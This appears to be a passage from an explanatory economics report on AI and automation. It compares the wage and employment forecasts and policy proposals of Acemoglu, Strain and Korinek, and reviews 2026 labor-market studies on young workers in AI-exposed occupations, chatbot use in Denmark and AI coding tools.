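In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) estimated that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980. They scored demographic groups of workers on task displacement, with high scores for groups that had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. They then checked whether high-scoring groups had fallen behind in pay, and used a model to add knock-on effects, such as displaced workers competing for other people's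 tasks. Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021) reported that men without a high-school degree earned 15 percent less in real terms than in 1980.

The percentage describes gaps between groups. If one group's pay rose by 40 percent while another's fell by 10 percent, automation would explain roughly 25 to 35 points of that 50-point gap. The estimate does not mean that automation cut average pay by half, and it does not directly measure unemployment. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that their measure mainly captures automation, with some offshoring, and that market power and the decline of unions played no major role. In his testimony, Acemoglu gave a looser range of "more than half, and perhaps as much as three quarters" of the surge in wage inequality.

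Smith doubts that automation did so much harm. He cites studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which companies that bought robots went on to hire more people. These studies don't settle whether robots reduce employment overall, because a company with robots can take business from rivals that then lay people off. Acemoglu's own work on American regions found lower employment and wages where robots spread fastest, but Smith also cites a study of automation patents that found gains in local employment. He also notes that American wage inequality has been flat since the early 2010s. There is strong evidence that automation widened pay gaps after 1980, but later technologies won't necessarily do the same.

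### What each of them wants government to do

Strain bases his policy views on his reading of history. In National Review he wrote that policymakers should treat most technological change as "exogenous," meaning that it comes from science and invention and policy has to adapt to it. He wants them to encourage work and keep a strong safety net for people who truly need it. He rejects pausing AI, a universal basic income large enough to live on, and a broad welfare state for the middle class, but he is open to larger earnings subsidies, which top up low pay.

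Acemoglu thinks government should influence what gets invented. In his testimony, he asks for federal research money for AI that helps teachers, nurses and electricians do more, perhaps through a new agency modeled on the National Institutes of Health. He would give people property rights over their data, tax digital advertising and restrict surveillance at work. Acemoglu and Johnson would also give workers a voice in how AI develops, and keep poorly tested systems out of decisions on hiring and firing.

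His proposal to tax labor and equipment at equal rates has the clearest economic logic. He estimates that the United States taxes labor at 25 to 30 percent but equipment and software at about 5 percent. Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $110 with a machine. If those taxes work as simple surcharges, the worker costs the firm at least $125 and the machine $115.50, so the firm automates even though the machine costs more before tax. Equal rates would remove that incentive for so-so automation.

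Three items on Strain's list of rejected policies come close to what Acemoglu proposes.

| Strain rejects | Acemoglu proposes | Extent of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital taxes to "level the playing field" between workers and machines | Equal tax rates on labor and equipment | Direct if capital taxes rise, but he would also accept lower payroll taxes |
| More bargaining power for workers, as a way to slow AI adoption | A worker voice in AI development | Partial, because his aim is to change AI's uses |
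| Antitrust action against tech companies' political influence | Antitrust action to reduce the dominance of a few firms | Same tool, but he also wants more competitors trying different ideas |

Strain also wants policy to encourage research and development, so research funding could be common ground. But he told Klein that government should "get out of the way" of the technology itself, as he thinks the Clinton administration did with the internet.

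Korinek would also steer AI, but he wants governments to plan for several scenarios and change how people receive income as well. Steering would not be enough if wages collapsed as they do in his models, because people would need another source of income, such as public transfers or part ownership of the machines.

Strain objects that a basic income would discourage people from working, which is a serious drawback when their work is valuable. But if an hour of human work earned only $1, society would lose little output when someone stayed home. If an earnings subsidy raised that person's pay to $20 an hour, 95 percent of the pay would be public money, and the subsidy would be close to a basic income with a work requirement. Strain might still prefer the subsidy, because he thinks work is good for people in itself, but he would then be defending it more on moral grounds than economic ones.

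### Whether anyone can steer technology

Smith argues that Acemoglu and Johnson never show that inventors have a "menu" of technologies to choose from. He found no example in their book of a union or government pushing a company toward a different invention to benefit workers. He also thinks they explain technologies' effects after the fact. For example, they praise the telegraph for creating jobs but blame modern communications for sending jobs abroad. He thinks a panel judging inventions in advance would be "throwing darts at a dartboard." Experts once expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed.

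The Economic Innovation Group makes a similar case. To identify a harmful technology, officials would have to predict whether it will replace or assist workers, how much it will raise productivity, whether suppliers and customers will hire as a result, and which later inventions will depend on it. For example, mechanical telephone switches hurt operators but led to the digital switches behind modern telecommunications. The group also fears that large AI companies, which know more than their regulators, would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. It favors helping displaced workers directly instead.

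Acemoglu's testimony predates Smith's review but answers part of it. He argued that computers served workers better when incentives favored it, and that differences between countries show that technology responds to institutions. He cited the self-driving car, which the Pentagon's research agency fostered through investments and competitions, as evidence that public money can steer invention. He conceded that it is "not certain" whether early computers were better suited to automation or whether companies neglected other uses, though he thinks neglect is more likely.

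The objection about prediction is convincing against any plan to approve or ban individual inventions. Acemoglu and Johnson partly accept it, writing in their book that automation taxes are not practical at present. The objection is much weaker against taxing equipment and labor equally, which requires no forecast about any particular machine. The current tax code already favors equipment over workers, so leaving it unchanged also steers technology. However, a higher tax on equipment would fall on tools that help workers as well as tools that replace them. The objection has intermediate force against research grants. The Economic Innovation Group accepts that grants shape technology but says the people awarding them don't consider demand for labor, which is essentially what Acemoglu proposes they do.

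Smith opposes steering, as Strain does, but the two only partly agree on alternatives. Smith prefers industry-wide wage bargaining and wage subsidies paid for by taxes on capital income. Strain also likes wage subsidies, but he has rejected stronger bargaining and higher capital taxes when their purpose is to slow AI.

### Proposals in 2026

In his March column for Project Syndicate, Strain raised his hopes for productivity growth to 5 or 6 percent a year, up to twice the pace of the internet boom. At 6 percent, living standards would double in about 12 years. He acknowledged that faster change makes it harder for laid-off workers to find jobs, but argued that the American system could absorb the change. He seems too confident about this. Lichtenberg cited an earlier Fortune report that nearly 75 percent of workers displaced by AI would not collect unemployment benefits. Bank of America is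 optimistic about jobs, but expects governments to face pressure for wage insurance, better unemployment benefits and help with retraining.

Taxing capital has also gained supporters in the technology industry. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed abolishing federal income tax for roughly 100 million Americans who earn less than $100,000, and taxing capital gains like ordinary income to pay for it. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI called in April for moving taxes from payrolls toward corporate income and capital gains, with a levy on automated labor that many people call a robot tax. OpenAI was concerned that automation could shrink payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare. Strain's published objection is to capital taxes meant to slow AI, so it does not clearly cover a tax meant to keep pensions solvent. Acemoglu's option of cutting payroll taxes has the same revenue problem,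 because Congress would have to replace the money.

Tawil argued in April that governments have reason to start acting without knowing which forecast is right. Better unemployment insurance is one such step, since it would help whether Strain's or Acemoglu's forecast proved right, although it would be far too small a response to a collapse in wages. Strain's position on steering technology is less settled than it was. He told Axios in July that steering should come first, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice to take most technological change as given.

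## What labor market data show so far

American unemployment was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, but employers had almost stopped adding jobs, and they cut 6,000 that month. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government took 78,000 jobs off its earlier counts for September and October.

The unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point because people left the labor force, which includes only those who have a job or are looking for one. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that about 178,000 people left in November and 1 million over the year. According to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), 6.9 million people were unemployed. If the million who left over the year had stayed and not found work, the rate would have been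 about 4.6 percent. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labor force, so AI may not have pushed any of them out.

Weak hiring may have other causes too. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quoted, argued that employers could not add many jobs because most people who want a job already have one. That is close to the worker shortage Strain predicted in 2023. But hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, which would be unusual in a severe worker shortage.

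A low overall rate can also hide large losses in a small group. If a group holds 5 percent of all jobs and loses a tenth of them, total employment falls by half a percent, which ordinary growth elsewhere can offset. Recent college graduates may be such a group. For decades, the workforce as a whole was about 30 percent more likely to be unemployed than they were. Now they are about a third more likely to be unemployed than the workforce as a whole, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*.

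### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has affected young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist.

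Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers had no comparable gap.

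The 19 percent figure is not directly comparable to the 16 percent decline that the same researchers reported in November 2025, because the earlier number came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. On the new, simpler measure, the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

This gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, so most of those affected would not appear in a count of layoffs. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and stock.

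Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to examine how people were using AI. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Claude to do tasks for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in such use was associated with a fall of about 10 percent. There was no similar decline in occupations where people used Claude to help with their own work, and employment of workers over 40 was slightly higher in those occupations. Interest rates or pandemic schooling would not obviously produce that pattern.

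One of the study's two serious weaknesses is that exposed occupations employ many more college graduates. In the main sample, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, but adjusting for education halved that to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjusted decline was 6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what colleges teach, or it may correctly remove the effect of some other problem that graduates have.

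The other weakness is that ADP's clients are not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources differ mainly on education, health care and public administration, and agree closely on professional, information and financial firms. The finding is therefore more reliable for those firms than for the whole economy.

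ADP's latest figures show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed.

### Whether the trouble began before ChatGPT

Several researchers think AI is being blamed for a weakening in the job market that started earlier. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupation was claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, this risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off. The risk tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once the researchers accounted for the rate, whether a month fell before or after ChatGPT's release explained almost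 nothing more.

They also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, a decline that again began before ChatGPT came out. But graduates whose courses covered more of the material that language models handle well found work faster after its release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were already losing ground. By their estimate, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020 and has since fallen 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by late 2022, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic level. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made no difference, although their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may suit factories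 better than offices.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. New graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so Frank's benefit records miss many of the people the Stanford study focuses on. Those records also end in October 2025. Higher interest rates are a good explanation for what happened in 2022, but they don't explain well why the gap was still widening in 2026.

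### What happened where people used AI

An occupation can be highly exposed even if few people in it use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared how AI users and nonusers in Denmark had fared before and after chatbots arrived. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

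Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The same was true of daily users and of workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This is less surprising given that people saved an average of only 3 percent of their time, according to Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), an earlier version of the study. If employers had passed half of that on to workers, pay would have risen by 1.5 percent, an effect too small for the 2026 estimates to rule out.

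Work did change in ways that don't appear in pay records. About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, when their employers did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with roughly 17 percent when employers promoted them. This is direct evidence of the new tasks that both Strain and Acemoglu count on, though nobody knows yet how much employment those tasks will support.

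Employment of young Danes in AI-exposed occupations also weakened, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not cut back on these workers more than other firms did. This counts against the view that AI caused the American decline, but it is not decisive. The comparison would not capture AI's effect on a firm that stopped hiring juniors because it expected better AI, or on one that lost business to a rival using AI.

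American researchers who studied 62 million résumés found the opposite. Firms that began adopting AI hired fewer junior workers while their number of senior staff kept growing, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's description of the study. The researchers identified adopters by their job postings for AI specialists, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such postings show which firms use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard's own records stop in December 2024, before AI coding agents became widely available.

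### Why the answers differ

The findings depend heavily on the choice of data. In a review of this research, Brookings contrasted the Stanford results with a 2025 study by the economists Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the government's monthly household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations. The survey is public and nationally representative, but it reaches too few people to provide much information about groups as small as 23-year-old accountants.

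| Study | People it covers | Data end | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers at ADP's clients | June 2026 | Jobs at new and small firms |
| Frank and colleagues, benefit records | People claiming unemployment insurance | October 2025 | Graduates looking for a first job |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 occupations | December 2024 | Effects that adopters and nonadopters share |

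Measures of AI exposure also differ. Some researchers ask people or language models to rate which tasks AI could do, and others look at what people use it for. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on the first kind of measure and low on the second. If employment fell in those occupations, it would look like an effect of AI only under the first kind of measure. Exposed occupations also tend to be ones that people can do from home and in which employers may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Either remote work or overhiring could explain a later decline in employment.

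Even a perfect rating of occupations would miss differences between employers. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, gave an example in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman 2026). Junior staff at the council mostly write analyses, and he thinks AI could now do 95 percent of what he did there in the 1990s. The National Economic Council hires similar people to run meetings and build coalitions, so he thinks their jobs are safer.

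### Looking for so-so automation

Acemoglu's fear of so-so automation is testable in principle, by looking for displacement without a matching gain in output.

Evidence from whole industries suggests the opposite. The economists Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared the same industry across states, since its exposure to AI can differ between them. A Texas oil company, for example, may employ more programmers than one in Oklahoma. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Output per worker was therefore about 3 percent higher. But the study measures exposure to AI, not use of it, and an industry can add staff overall while turning away beginners.

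Data on software development show more closely how AI affects output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers saved up to 180 percent more batches of code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, or finished versions for people to use. The release figure excludes the most autonomous agents, which cannot publish software by themselves.

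Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review, test and launch what AI writes. They also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had multiplied in most of them, but total use of new apps had not grown. Either many of the extra apps are poor or customers have not found them yet.

This looks like so-so automation, but the study does not establish that. The researchers did not measure whether any developer lost a job, could not see software that companies build for their own use, and had only indirect measures of quality. A 30 percent gain is also large for most industries. It would let a company publish the same number of releases with 23 percent fewer developers, or keep everyone and publish more. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, describes both as options for managers. The choice depends on how much more software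 customers want.

Better evidence of displacement comes from freelancing. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, postings for writing and coding work on one large platform fell 21 percent relative to postings for manual work within months of ChatGPT's release. A researcher would also need to know how much the clients saved and how good the results were before calling this so-so automation.

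### How fast AI is improving

All of these studies cover AI that could do only some of what people do. Companies have not yet deployed the far more capable AI that Korinek warns about, and in his models wages can rise before they collapse, so today's stable employment does not show whether he is right.

The pace of improvement is more relevant to his forecast. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019. At the faster pace, the length grows sixteenfold in a year, which makes Korinek's shorter timelines more plausible. But an employer would need AI to succeed far more than half the time before replacing anyone with it, and many jobs consist largely of other kinds of work, like the meetings in Furman's example.

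Most economists expect much milder effects than Korinek fears, even from very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now.

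If that happened, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected the economy to grow by about 3.5 percent a year, far below the 18 percent in one of Korinek's models. These headline forecasts don't cover wages, so they give little indication of whether the remaining jobs would pay well.

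AI has improved since the survey closed, and some respondents might now consider rapid progress more likely. That would not necessarily bring their views closer to Korinek's. In the full working paper of the same title, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

### How the three forecasts are doing

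Strain's forecast about unemployment has held up well. The unemployment rate is low, and neither the American nor the Danish payroll records show widespread job losses. His promise of higher incomes has less support, since pay has recently risen more slowly than prices and Danish chatbot users earned no more than non-users. The Stanford results are also evidence against his comment in August that AI had spread little beyond coding, because the gap for young workers remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations and technology firms.

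Acemoglu can point to how little AI has changed earnings so far. He can also point to young workers losing ground mainly where AI did tasks for people, as his argument about the direction of technology would predict. Even the coding study is roughly in line with his estimate of AI's gains. If developers publish 30 percent more releases, each release takes about 23 percent less of their time, a slightly smaller labor saving than he assumed for tasks that AI can do. The industry figures fit his views least well, because output and employment rose together where exposure to AI was higher.

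The data are least informative about Korinek's predictions. He expected office workers to lose out before manual workers if AI advanced quickly, and the weak hiring of young people into office jobs exposed to AI is consistent with an early stage of that. But experienced workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs and base pay has not dropped, so employers evidently still need people for much of this work.
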